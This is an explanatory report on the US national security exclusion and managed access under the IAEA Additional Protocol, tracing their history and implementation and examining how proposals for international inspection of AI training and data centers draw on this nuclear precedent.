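# The US national security exclusion in the IAEA Additional Protocol and its use as a model for AI inspection

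## Why did the United States agree to nuclear inspections it did not have to accept?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear activities. Most of its inspections check whether states that promised never to own nuclear weapons are keeping that promise. The United States may lawfully keep its nuclear weapons, yet it also admits IAEA inspectors. It signed a first inspection agreement in 1977 and later accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. Both agreements contain a national security exclusion, which lets the United States keep inspectors away from anything of "direct national security significance". Some writers who want international inspection of advanced AI now look to the IAEA as a model.

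### What safeguards check, and in which states

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material and activities. They rely mainly on bookkeeping. An operator reports how much uranium or plutonium a plant holds, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count, measure and sample. Between visits, surveillance equipment and seals that show tampering guard against secret removals of material. *International Safeguards*, a 2012 guide from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American civil nuclear plants, describes accounts that track material down to the gram, kilogram and individual item. Once a year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to its 35-state Board of Governors.

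The duty to accept safeguards comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, took effect in March 1970 and now has 191 parties (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026). The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and only five qualify: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts safeguards whose only purpose is to verify that it does not move material from peaceful uses into weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states have made no such promise, so inspectors would have none to verify there. Hibbs (2013), in the Carnegie Endowment article *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, adds a political reason for exempting them, which is that many of the treaty's advocates cared above all about keeping more countries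 from joining the five.

### The complaint of the 1960s and Johnson's answer

The non-nuclear-weapon states thought the arrangement unfair, and those with large nuclear industries also had commercial objections. *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, which Goldschmidt wrote in 1980 while chairing the IAEA's board, describes two fears. Foreign inspectors might take industrial secrets from reactors and fuel plants, and firms in the nuclear-weapon states would have an edge in the world market because they were free of inspection and benefited from military research. These concerns were strongest in West Germany, Japan and Italy. Under earlier deals, such countries had accepted limits in return for nuclear assistance, but now they had to accept limits while also giving up nuclear weapons.

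An internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), compiled around the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, records that the treaty's article on safeguards was still unsettled in the autumn of 1967. Moscow would not present the other agreed changes to the treaty until it was resolved. The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the Geneva disarmament talks had quietly shelved a Swedish amendment that would have required the nuclear powers to place their peaceful activities under safeguards step by step. They also rejected an Indian demand for controls on all parties. Japan thought the IAEA's existing system so intrusive that it would endanger Japanese industry. The West German foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wrote to Washington that Bonn could accept an arrangement in which the Americans and British accepted controls voluntarily, provided that West Germany did not have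 to undergo inspections by both the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community. Canada dropped its objection that the article was discriminatory once it expected the Americans and British to offer to accept controls.

Johnson made that offer in public in December 1967. He said the United States was not asking others to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards took effect under the treaty, the IAEA could apply them to all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Prime Minister Harold Wilson made a similar promise for Britain. The Soviet Union declared that it would not do the same.

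Accepting inspections meant that the United States would share its allies' risk of espionage, since IAEA inspectors who could spy on a German fuel plant could spy on an American one too. Allies welcomed the offer, but negotiations remained difficult. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) records that Italy still supported none of the three drafts of the safeguards article then under discussion, and that senior State Department officials suggested retreating to a clause that merely recommended safeguards. The deadlock ended in January 1968, when Moscow accepted the American draft. The offer removed one strong argument against the treaty, but ACDA does not credit it with settling the matter.

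Goldschmidt thought the gesture was mostly psychological. The US and British governments alone still decided which plants to exempt on national security grounds, and the IAEA was unlikely to spend much money or manpower on inspecting the rest when this had no practical value. Goldschmidt compared the two governments to a traveller who can choose which suitcases customs officers open.

### The voluntary offer agreement

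The promise became law only in 1980, when the safeguards agreement that the United States had signed with the IAEA in 1977 took effect. Such an agreement is usually called a voluntary offer agreement, because a nuclear-weapon state accepts it without being obliged to. All five nuclear-weapon states eventually concluded one, including the Soviet Union. According to Hibbs, the American and British agreements come close on paper to what Johnson had pledged, while the other three are narrower. None gives the IAEA anything like the rights it has in a state without nuclear weapons.

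The US government lists the facilities eligible for inspection, which are those it has reviewed and found to have no direct link to national security. It may add or remove facilities as it sees fit. The IAEA then picks from the list. When it picks a facility, the operator fills in a questionnaire on the building's design and how material flows through it, and the operator, the regulator and the IAEA negotiate how safeguards will work there. The IAEA normally announces its visits in advance, and an American official accompanies the inspectors.

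Very few plants have gone through this, despite the offer of "all nuclear activities." In June 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted about 265 eligible facilities among those it licensed. The IAEA had selected four of them, or 1.5 percent, which were submitting accounts of their nuclear material. Inspectors were visiting only one site in the country, a storage vault at Savannah River in South Carolina. The vault belongs to the Department of Energy, so it is not among the 265. Many more facilities had been inspected at some time since 1980.

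### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked whether a state's declarations were accurate, mainly by visiting the sites it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq, a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had built nuclear facilities without declaring them. A year later, the IAEA discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium at a declared reactor and hidden the work from inspectors. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024) traces the Additional Protocol to these two cases.

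The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state could sign in addition to its safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it reports on far more than its stocks of nuclear material, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of specialised equipment. It also grants complementary access, which allows inspectors to make visits beyond routine inspections to look for undeclared work or resolve a doubt about a declaration. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours when they are already on the site. They may take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of unreported activity.

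All this would fall on the states without nuclear weapons, and the dispute of 1967 resumed. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) reconstructs it from the drafting committee's records. In October 1996 the nuclear-weapon states joined India in asking for a title that would confine the protocol to states already under comprehensive safeguards. Russia argued that monitoring the vast number of nuclear sites in the five nuclear-weapon states would cost a tremendous amount. By January 1997 most of the five had decided to accept some of the measures. The committee's chairman promised that the board would vote only after hearing what each of the five would do, so that states with and without nuclear weapons would move with "a certain degree of parallelism". Japan, supported by Germany, stressed the importance of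 that phrase.

The nuclear-weapon states remained free to choose which measures they would accept. Australia had wanted to require them to consult the IAEA before choosing, but China and Russia objected, and the requirement was removed from the text.

At the board meeting on 15 May 1997, the American delegation read a letter in which President Clinton said the United States would accept the whole protocol, in legally binding form, except where it involved information or locations of direct national security significance. France and Britain offered measures tied to their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Russia and China offered similar measures but without complementary access. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the board could not have reached consensus without these five commitments. The US Department of Energy paid for their study, so this conclusion calls for some caution,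 but the Japanese and German statements in the record also support it.

The United States signed its own protocol on 12 June 1998. The Senate gave its consent on 31 March 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006, and the protocol took effect on 6 January 2009, more than ten years after signature. The United States had promised the most of the five nuclear-weapon states, but it was the last to bring its protocol into force. China's took effect in 2002, the French and British ones in 2004, and Russia's in 2007.

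### What American acceptance was for

The official reasons hardly changed in forty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol*, a 2020 question-and-answer page, says the United States signed to show its commitment to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to prove that the protocol would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage. Congress gave similar reasons in the findings of the 2006 law, now *22 U.S.C. § 8101*. The findings call American acceptance "completely voluntary" and say that it would open American civil activities to the same inspections other states undergo and "may encourage" those states to conclude their own protocols.

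The inspections were never meant to catch the United States making weapons. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the protocol helps the IAEA detect hidden nuclear work or breaches of the treaty elsewhere, while the American version, with nearly the same text, helps it develop tools and techniques for use in states without nuclear weapons. Safeguards at a selected American plant do check that the material there stays in peaceful use. But they apply only to plants on a list that the US government can shorten, and they don't show how many warheads the country builds.

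It is harder to establish whether the American example persuaded other states. By March 2026, 144 states were applying additional protocols, according to *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026), a paper by the twelve governments of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative. Japan's protocol took effect in 1999 and Germany's in 2004, well before the American one. If American conduct influenced these two states, it was probably through the promise of 1997 and the signature of 1998, since no inspection under the American protocol had yet taken place. Some states refuse a protocol for unrelated reasons. Egypt, for example, will not accept one until Israel joins the treaty or the region agrees to a zone free of nuclear weapons.

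### The demand for wider inspection

Many governments still think the nuclear-weapon states open too little to inspection. The 2010 conference that reviewed the treaty adopted a plan whose Action 30 calls for wider safeguards at peaceful facilities in those states, but under their voluntary offer agreements, in the most economical way and within the IAEA's resources. Full safeguards would apply to every state only after nuclear weapons had been completely eliminated. Hibbs reports that at the IAEA board in June 2013, one governor cited Action 30 and urged all five nuclear-weapon states to widen their offers, especially for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material usable in bombs.

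The counterargument is about money. Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated in 1996 that safeguarding all nuclear material at about 875 locations in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, more than four times the 8,200 that the IAEA then needed for all its work. A slightly earlier internal IAEA calculation put the cost of covering all civil activities in the five states at more than twice its annual safeguards budget. The IAEA would usually learn almost nothing in return, because safeguarding one more reactor in a country with a lawful arsenal rules out very little. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA until 2009, the policy was to add such inspections only if they brought a specific benefit or if a member state paid. The United States paid for some, including checks on the dilution of bomb-grade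 uranium into reactor fuel.

The reply is sound for inspections added one plant at a time but, as Hibbs acknowledges, weaker against the demand to inspect every peaceful facility in a nuclear-weapon state. Safeguards on all of those facilities could give some assurance that civil material was not feeding the weapons program, and their value would be beyond dispute under a treaty that banned the production of new bomb material. Inspection in the United States therefore yields little partly because the IAEA inspects so little there. Complete coverage would yield more, but neither the rich nor the poor members of the IAEA have wanted to pay for it.

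The dispute has not changed since. The 2026 review conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026) attributes the failure to several disputes, mainly the one between the United States and Iran over Iran's nuclear program, and does not list wider safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states among them. Before the conference, the twelve governments of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, which include Germany and Japan, had asked that all earlier commitments remain valid, which would include Action 30. But their recommendations on safeguards contain no new call for inspection in the nuclear-weapon states.

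## How do the exclusion and managed access work in practice?

The American protocol reproduces the Model Additional Protocol and adds two paragraphs to Article 1. Article 1.b contains the national security exclusion, and Article 1.c gives the United States a special right to managed access. Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that protect sensitive information. For example, equipment may be covered or inspectors' routes restricted. Every state with a full Additional Protocol also has a more general right to managed access under Article 7.

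### What the three clauses allow

Article 1.b, as reprinted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, requires the United States to apply the protocol and let the IAEA apply it, "excluding only instances where its application would result in access" to activities with direct national security significance, or to locations or information associated with them. On a plain reading, officials would decide case by case whether a particular visit, document or measurement would expose something protected. But "associated with" covers much more than weapons work, since a civil laboratory might share a building or a contractor with a weapons program. Article 18, which defines the protocol's technical terms, does not define "direct national security significance".

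Article 1.c covers the same activities, locations and information as Article 1.b, and applies "without prejudice" to it. It lets the government admit inspectors under restrictions where it could have kept them out. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (2004), in *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, had in mind installations where unclassified civil work takes place alongside national security work. A side agreement signed with the protocol lists some of the permitted measures. Staff may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit instruments and sampling to the purpose of the visit. In exceptional cases, they may let only individual inspectors into parts of a site. The Senate treated the list as illustrative, so officials may use other measures.

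Article 7 allows managed access to stop the spread of information useful to bomb-makers, meet safety and physical protection requirements, or protect commercial secrets. German and Japanese companies have the same protection under it as American ones. Under the Model Protocol, managed access must still let the IAEA do what it needs to give credible assurance that a location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

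That limit should also hold in the United States. Linton Brooks, who then ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of American warheads, told the committee that the American protocol contains "every word" of the Model Protocol. But the limit applies to arrangements made under Article 7. Paragraphs 1.b and 1.c have no similar limit, so they do not oblige the United States to leave inspectors able to reach a conclusion when it restricts access for national security. Under Article 5, a state that cannot give access to certain places, such as research laboratories and equipment makers, must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means. According to the committee, invoking the exclusion releases the United States from that duty too.

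### Who decides

Article 1.b does not specify who decides whether an activity qualifies, and the United States has claimed that role. In the committee's paraphrase, the exclusion applies "where the United States decides" that access would result, but the article does not contain those words. Brooks testified that the government could invoke the exclusion unilaterally and without explanation, and that the IAEA had no right to challenge or question the decision. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, said the United States could deny access "anytime, anyplace."

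In April 2002 the American ambassador in Vienna, Kenneth Brill, wrote to IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of Articles 1.b and 1.c, and that its decisions about them were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party". ElBaradei sent no official reply, and the Americans had not asked for one. Senate staff who raised the letter with IAEA officials in Washington and Vienna found no sign of a negative reaction. The lack of a reply is weak evidence that the IAEA consented, but the agency had little reason to object because it knew that the United States would lawfully have undeclared nuclear activities.

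Within the US government, the department whose secrets are at stake makes the decision. It is supposed to follow principles that the committee saw in a classified study, so outsiders cannot check a decision against them. Brooks assured senators that this was "not a national inconvenience exemption". Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the committee, called the exclusion a "trump card" in the Congressional Record's *Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency Regarding Safeguards* (2004). The United States could use it to leave a facility undeclared, withhold information, refuse an inspection or halt one already under way.

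Of these uses, leaving things undeclared probably matters most. Brill's letter explained that the United States would report only unclassified activities, and only where it had already determined that inspectors could have enough access to check the report. A state without nuclear weapons, by contrast, must report everything the protocol covers and then work out how to protect its secrets during a visit. Because the United States leaves out places it is not prepared to show, inspectors should rarely be refused access to a declared location. The IAEA may still ask to see an undeclared location, but the Code of Federal Regulations provides for such visits only "as agreed to by the U.S. Government".

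### What Congress added in 2006

The implementing law of 2006 turned this discretion into fixed rules. Under the U.S. Code, officials may not hand over classified information, and they may not declare any current or former Defense Department or Energy Department site "of direct national security significance" or open it to inspection. The protocol excludes "instances", but the law closes whole sites, even to a visit that would reveal nothing sensitive. The word "former" matters because the protocol otherwise gives the IAEA access to decommissioned facilities, though a retired site without national security significance could still be declared.

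The law departs furthest from the protocol on environmental sampling. The protocol lets inspectors take samples, but in the United States they may do so only after the president has reported three findings to Congress:

- The sampling is necessary to make the IAEA better at detecting undeclared nuclear activities in states without nuclear weapons.
- It will not give the IAEA access to anything of direct national security significance.
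- The United States has had enough opportunity to consult the IAEA, or has itself asked for the visit.

Congress cited Article 1.b as its authority for all three, but only the second matches the article's wording. If inspectors wanted to swab a surface in a civil fuel plant with no defense work nearby, Article 1.b would give no ground for refusing, yet American officials would have to refuse until the president certified that the swab was necessary. Congress also specified that setting a good example does not by itself make sampling necessary, although the United States accepted the protocol largely to set an example. The statute binds American officials but cannot change what the United States owes the IAEA, so such a refusal would be hard to reconcile with the words "only instances" in Article 1.b.

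The law also requires American officials to accompany inspectors at all times. It bars nationals of countries on the State Department's list of sponsors of terrorism from entering the United States to inspect. The protocol already allowed the government to reject any individual inspector, so the law makes rejection mandatory in these cases. At least every five years, the president must order an assessment of how secrets could leak from the sites open to inspection.

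Congress also protected companies. The owner or operator of a site must receive written notice of each visit, with its purpose, the reason for choosing the site, the planned activities and the inspectors' names. The U.S. Code provides for search warrants, which can limit a visit's scope. Unless the protocol requires it, inspectors may not examine data on finances, sales, prices, personnel, patents or research. The law also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agencies from visits to private sites (U.S. Code, *Requirement for authority to conduct complementary access*), presumably so that a nuclear visit cannot also serve as a pollution or safety inspection.

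Congress also oversees the declarations. The president must send Congress the list of sites at least 60 days before the IAEA receives it, and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each site. The Senate's terms of consent let Congress block an addition to the list by joint resolution, on grounds of direct national security significance.

### A defense contractor with something to report

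A company might make centrifuge parts for a civil uranium enrichment plant and, in the building next door, do secret uranium research for the Defense Department. The United States has to declare the manufacture of centrifuge parts, so the company would have to report that work to the Commerce Department.

The Defense Department's procurement rules, known as DFARS, cover this situation. DFARS's *Contract clause* requires a term in contracts for research or major weapons programs that involve fissionable material, other radiological material or nuclear power technology. That term, DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractor's Activities are Subject to Reporting* (2009), sets out these steps.

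1. The company immediately notifies the Defense Department official in charge of the program, in writing. It explains where the defense work is in relation to the reportable work, and whether the two are close enough for an inspection of one to reveal the other. It must not delay its report to the Commerce Department while it waits for an answer.
2. The program manager either orders a security assessment or sends the department's treaty office a written case for an exclusion.
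3. If there is an assessment, the company gets at least 30 days' notice and must let the assessors in. They look for ways in which IAEA inspectors could learn about the defense work.
4. The department tells the company what weaknesses it found, whether the site needs more security, and whether it will apply the exclusion.
5. If it does, the company must refuse entry to the IAEA. If it does not, the company must use managed access to hide the defense work.

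The company's report then goes through a second review. In Instruction 2060.03, *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements*, the Department of Defense (2019) requires its branches to examine every proposed declaration within 60 days, including those collected by other agencies. They can have less time than that, because annual reports are due at the Commerce Department by 31 January and at the IAEA by 15 May, and Congress must see changes to the list of sites 60 days before they go to the IAEA. A report filed on the last day would leave about six weeks for the military review.

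Under the instruction, reviewers should prefer exclusion when they are unsure. If they lack essential information about an activity, they leave it out of the declaration until they have it. Even after an activity is declared, a branch may have it excluded at any time because of a new threat, a new purchase or a change in operations. If the IAEA visits the factory, a Defense Department representative may join the American host team. If the representative thinks covers and restricted routes will not be enough, and the treaty's deadlines leave no time to resolve the disagreement, the exclusion applies by default.

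The department defines activities of direct national security significance to include any of its current or former activities "associated with military, national security, or homeland defense capability or intent", including training, supply and staffing. Protected information can be unclassified. The Department of the Navy (2018) treats every Defense Department installation and all defense-funded research and development as protected. These definitions are so broad that the word "direct" in Article 1.b does little to limit the exclusion. The Navy also considers managed access inadequate for the propulsion spaces of nuclear ships, because covering enough to hide the design would probably stop staff from monitoring the plant.

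The use of the exclusion also has limits. Reviewers must approve a proposed declaration that has no connection to a protected defense site or activity. During visits, the department is to use managed access as far as possible and invoke the exclusion only when managed access would fail. At the imaginary company, inspectors could see the centrifuge workshop if a locked door and an agreed route were enough to hide the research. If the two projects shared staff and machines, the department would probably keep inspectors out of both.

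Few companies seem to go through this process. The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Information Collection Requirement* (2024) estimates ten notifications a year. That figure was calculated to estimate paperwork, and it does not show how many notifications lead to an exclusion.

### The record since 2009

The first American declaration is public, at least in draft. President Obama sent it to Congress on 5 May 2009, and the House of Representatives printed it. The printed pages carry the heading "highly confidential safeguards sensitive", and one entry describes a study of whether commercial reprocessing of nuclear fuel was feasible (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017) points out that other nuclear-weapon states have not published the information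 they give the IAEA, and treats the American list as proof that they could be more open. The United States has to update the declaration every year, but no later version is known to be public.

There appear to be no public figures on how many complementary access visits the IAEA has made in the United States, how often American officials used managed access during them, or how often a department invoked the exclusion. The Senate expected few visits. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said the administration had assured the committee that an inspection was very unlikely. The committee noted that every IAEA inspection in the country since 1993 had taken place at American request. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the IAEA has inspected twelve of its licensed facilities since 1980, but those inspections took place under the older safeguards agreement.

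The lack of figures does not mean that the government rarely uses the exclusion. When officials leave a site off the declaration, there is no refused visit to count. If they remove a site from the list for national security reasons, they must tell Congress, but the committee expected that some of these notices would be classified. The same secrecy makes it impossible to show that departments abuse the exclusion.

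Some uses of the exclusion are public because the government announced them in advance as general rules. Brill's letter ruled out location-specific sampling at any current or former nuclear weapons production site. The Defense Department declares none of its activities. The sampling provisions of the 2006 law are titled as applications of the national security exclusion. These best-documented uses cover whole categories of places and methods, although the clause was written for "instances".

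### The other four nuclear-weapon states

Britain, France, Russia and China protected their weapons programs differently, by accepting less of the Model Protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies finds no national security exclusion in the British and French protocols. Both keep to the limits the two governments set in 1997, so a purely domestic civil project can fall outside them without any official invoking national security. Britain revised its protocol in 2020 and gave inspectors more room to use their techniques. The Senate committee reported that the original British text allowed wide-area sampling only to detect secret work in states without nuclear weapons.

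Russia and China report their nuclear trade and cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states but, in line with their 1997 offers, admit no inspectors under their protocols. The American protocol covers far more on paper than theirs, including purely domestic research, mining and manufacturing. What it covers in practice depends on how much the US government chooses to exclude.

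## How do proposals for AI inspection use the nuclear precedent?

An "IAEA for AI" would be an international body that sets standards for advanced AI and checks whether developers and governments comply. Public figures including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, have pointed to the IAEA as a model, and many papers discuss how far the comparison holds. None of these papers appears to cite the US national security exclusion by name. A few mention the special agreements of the nuclear-weapon states, and the others refer only to IAEA inspection in general.

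### Who mentions the American agreements

Von Knebel's *Case Study*, an undated review of IAEA safeguards and their lessons for AI standards, comes closest to discussing the US exclusion. It lists voluntary offer agreements as a separate type and notes that states with such an agreement can accept only some parts of an Additional Protocol. But none of the thirteen lessons for AI at the end covers what the United States kept out of its own protocol.

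In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs. Krawec mentions voluntary offer agreements and Additional Protocols but leaves their nature and implementation outside the study's scope. Two of the three tools discussed at length, a shared database of public information about AI and voluntary reporting by developers, need no treaty. Krawec rates the database as highly feasible and voluntary reporting as moderately feasible.

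The third tool is the itemized list of nuclear material that a plant gives the IAEA. In the AI version, a data center would confidentially report all its hardware, from chips and memory to cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand such reports. The American nuclear record suggests that creating one would not be enough, because how widely a tool applies depends on the type of agreement a state has signed. The IAEA has existed since 1957, yet in 2012 only a handful of American plants were submitting these lists to it.

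Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, draws on IAEA inspection only in general terms. Wasil's concern about powerful states is enforcement, as when the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, or when stricter measures against Syria over chemical weapons stalled in the UN Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. Wasil does not discuss privileges written into the inspection agreements. Any lesson for AI from the American exclusion is therefore an inference that these authors have not made.

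### Leading by example

Von Knebel argues that a leading AI lab could reassure its rivals by accepting oversight, much as the United States meant to reassure other countries' nuclear industries by accepting safeguards. A lab that joined a similar program would give competitors some evidence that they could be safe without losing business. Von Knebel thinks the effect might be stronger for AI, because labs sell to the public and could advertise that they had passed inspection.

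The two situations differ in ways that von Knebel does not discuss. Johnson made his offer in response to a complaint from states that were about to come under compulsory inspection. No treaty is about to impose inspection on a lab's rivals, so a lab that volunteered for it could show them only that oversight is bearable. The United States also opened its civil industry while keeping its weapons work closed, whereas a lab would be letting outsiders near its most valuable work. That would make the lab's offer more convincing but also harder to make.

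Von Knebel also attributes the wide acceptance of safeguards to their universal, "non-discriminatory" character. The history of the American offer suggests otherwise, since Johnson made it in response to complaints of discrimination.

### Starting with a partial regime

A more cautious use of the precedent is to begin with weak inspection and strengthen it later. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares how states verified three kinds of agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and bans on nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, although at most a few states are known to have attempted serious violations. All of these systems replaced weaker ones. IAEA inspection, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities.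 Washington and Moscow accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

Baker recommends building a limited system for checking AI training that uses thousands of specialized chips. Its legal powers should be flexible enough for governments to close gaps in the system quickly once they have the will. Researchers would also need to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. With both preparations, Baker expects the main foreseeable difficulties to be no greater than those nuclear treaties have already handled. For instance, states might dislike revealing where their data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than what states accept for nonproliferation.

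The discoveries in Iraq led governments to greatly strengthen nonproliferation inspections, mainly for states without nuclear weapons. The American exclusion kept the same key words from 1967 to 1998, and Congress later made it more rigid. A partial AI regime might develop just as unevenly, with more inspection for most members and a lasting exemption for the strongest.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a sequence for building an International AI Agency, which would harmonize and monitor national regulation. It has five phases:

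1. Governments run their first tests of the most advanced models.
2. Their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that do this testing, develop their international network.
3. States work out common safeguards through international AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether states comply.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centers.

Belfield thinks this is practical because few organizations would need watching. Perhaps five to ten companies can carry out the largest training runs, in which a developer uses huge numbers of chips to produce a new model. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three firms, while the nuclear goods under export control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep requiring ever more computing power, and concedes that the plan would be much less compelling if it stopped doing so.

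States would have a reason to join, because only those with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. But this rule would build on existing export controls, which are largely American, so it would put much less pressure on the United States than on countries that need to import chips. The United States would need another motive for accepting inspectors, as it did in the 1960s.

### Managed access to a data center

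Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, includes managed access in an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Both countries would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computation. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other is doing, but would not cap what either may build. National laws would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested a breach.

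Daley adds a requirement called "filterability". Monitoring should separate the finding on compliance from everything else inspectors might learn, and the inspected side should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Under the US Additional Protocol, by contrast, the United States protects sensitive information mostly through its power to restrict or refuse access.

Daley does not describe what inspectors would do on site. Other papers propose tasks for them, and the American nuclear rules show how a host can limit what they see. Together, these suggest a possible procedure for inspecting a covered cluster, meaning a group of AI chips large enough to fall under an inspection agreement. The procedure as a whole is an inference that none of these authors sets out.

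1. **Declaration.** The operator files a confidential hardware inventory of the kind Krawec describes. The cluster should stand apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites, an arrangement listed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets.
2. **Monitoring.** The secretariat receives regular usage reports. One method that Belfield describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the content of its work.
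3. **Request.** If the reports and the inventory disagree, the secretariat asks for a visit.
4. **Preparation.** The two sides agree on a route. As at an American nuclear site, staff log off computers, put away papers and cover equipment that has nothing to do with the visit.
5. **Counting and checking.** Inspectors count the chips, compare their identifying numbers with the inventory and work out whether total computing power is within the agreed limit, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes. They look for tampering with the chips and check that any seals from an earlier visit are intact. They might also install cameras, an option in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published.
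6. **Reading records.** The operator shows when large training runs took place, how many chips they used and for how long. It withholds the code and the model weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and which would let a thief run a copy.

Counting hardware is the part of AI inspection with the firmest precedent. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares the treaty's focus on counting specific hardware to the inspection of data centers.

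The records are a harder problem, because a log with little enough detail to protect secrets may also have too little to show whether a run broke the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a way around this, using special verification hardware in data centers and a separate data center, checked by both sides, where computers could test a claim without revealing the data behind it. According to the paper, verifying rules on AI in data centers could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort. Daley is less confident and says it is conjecture whether such monitoring can keep secrets safe from a hostile state.

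An AI agreement would also have to settle what happens when the operator withholds too much. The Model Additional Protocol's general rule requires that inspectors still be able to do their job under managed access, but the national security paragraph in the US version does not. If an AI agreement followed the general rule, an operator who redacted the training records would have to answer the inspectors' question in some other way.

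Daley's joint secretariat would be unusual for an agreement between two states. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones, and institutional inspectors relied far more on remote monitoring. A 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China each run their own verification.

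For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new inspectorate, organized like the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. Staffing would be difficult because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

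### What Washington accepts now

The US government has begun to examine advanced models, but mostly on a voluntary basis. In an executive order signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a framework for government access to models before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, a developer may give the government up to 30 days with a "covered frontier model" before releasing it to trusted partners. A classified process assesses whether a model's hacking abilities are advanced enough to qualify. Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision and that developers' confidential information and intellectual property are protected. The order also states that it does not create any mandatory licensing.

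Domestic control is less voluntary than the order suggests. Later in June, government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September 2026. He promised to give outside safety evaluators desks in its offices, access badges and a view of its training and safety procedures. Ough (2026), in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*, reports that the evaluators could publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, including "the access they received or didn't receive". Elon Musk and Altman voiced support within hours. Amodei's promise closely matches von Knebel's idea of a leading lab that sets an example, but support from rival executives does not yet show that their companies will accept the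 same scrutiny.

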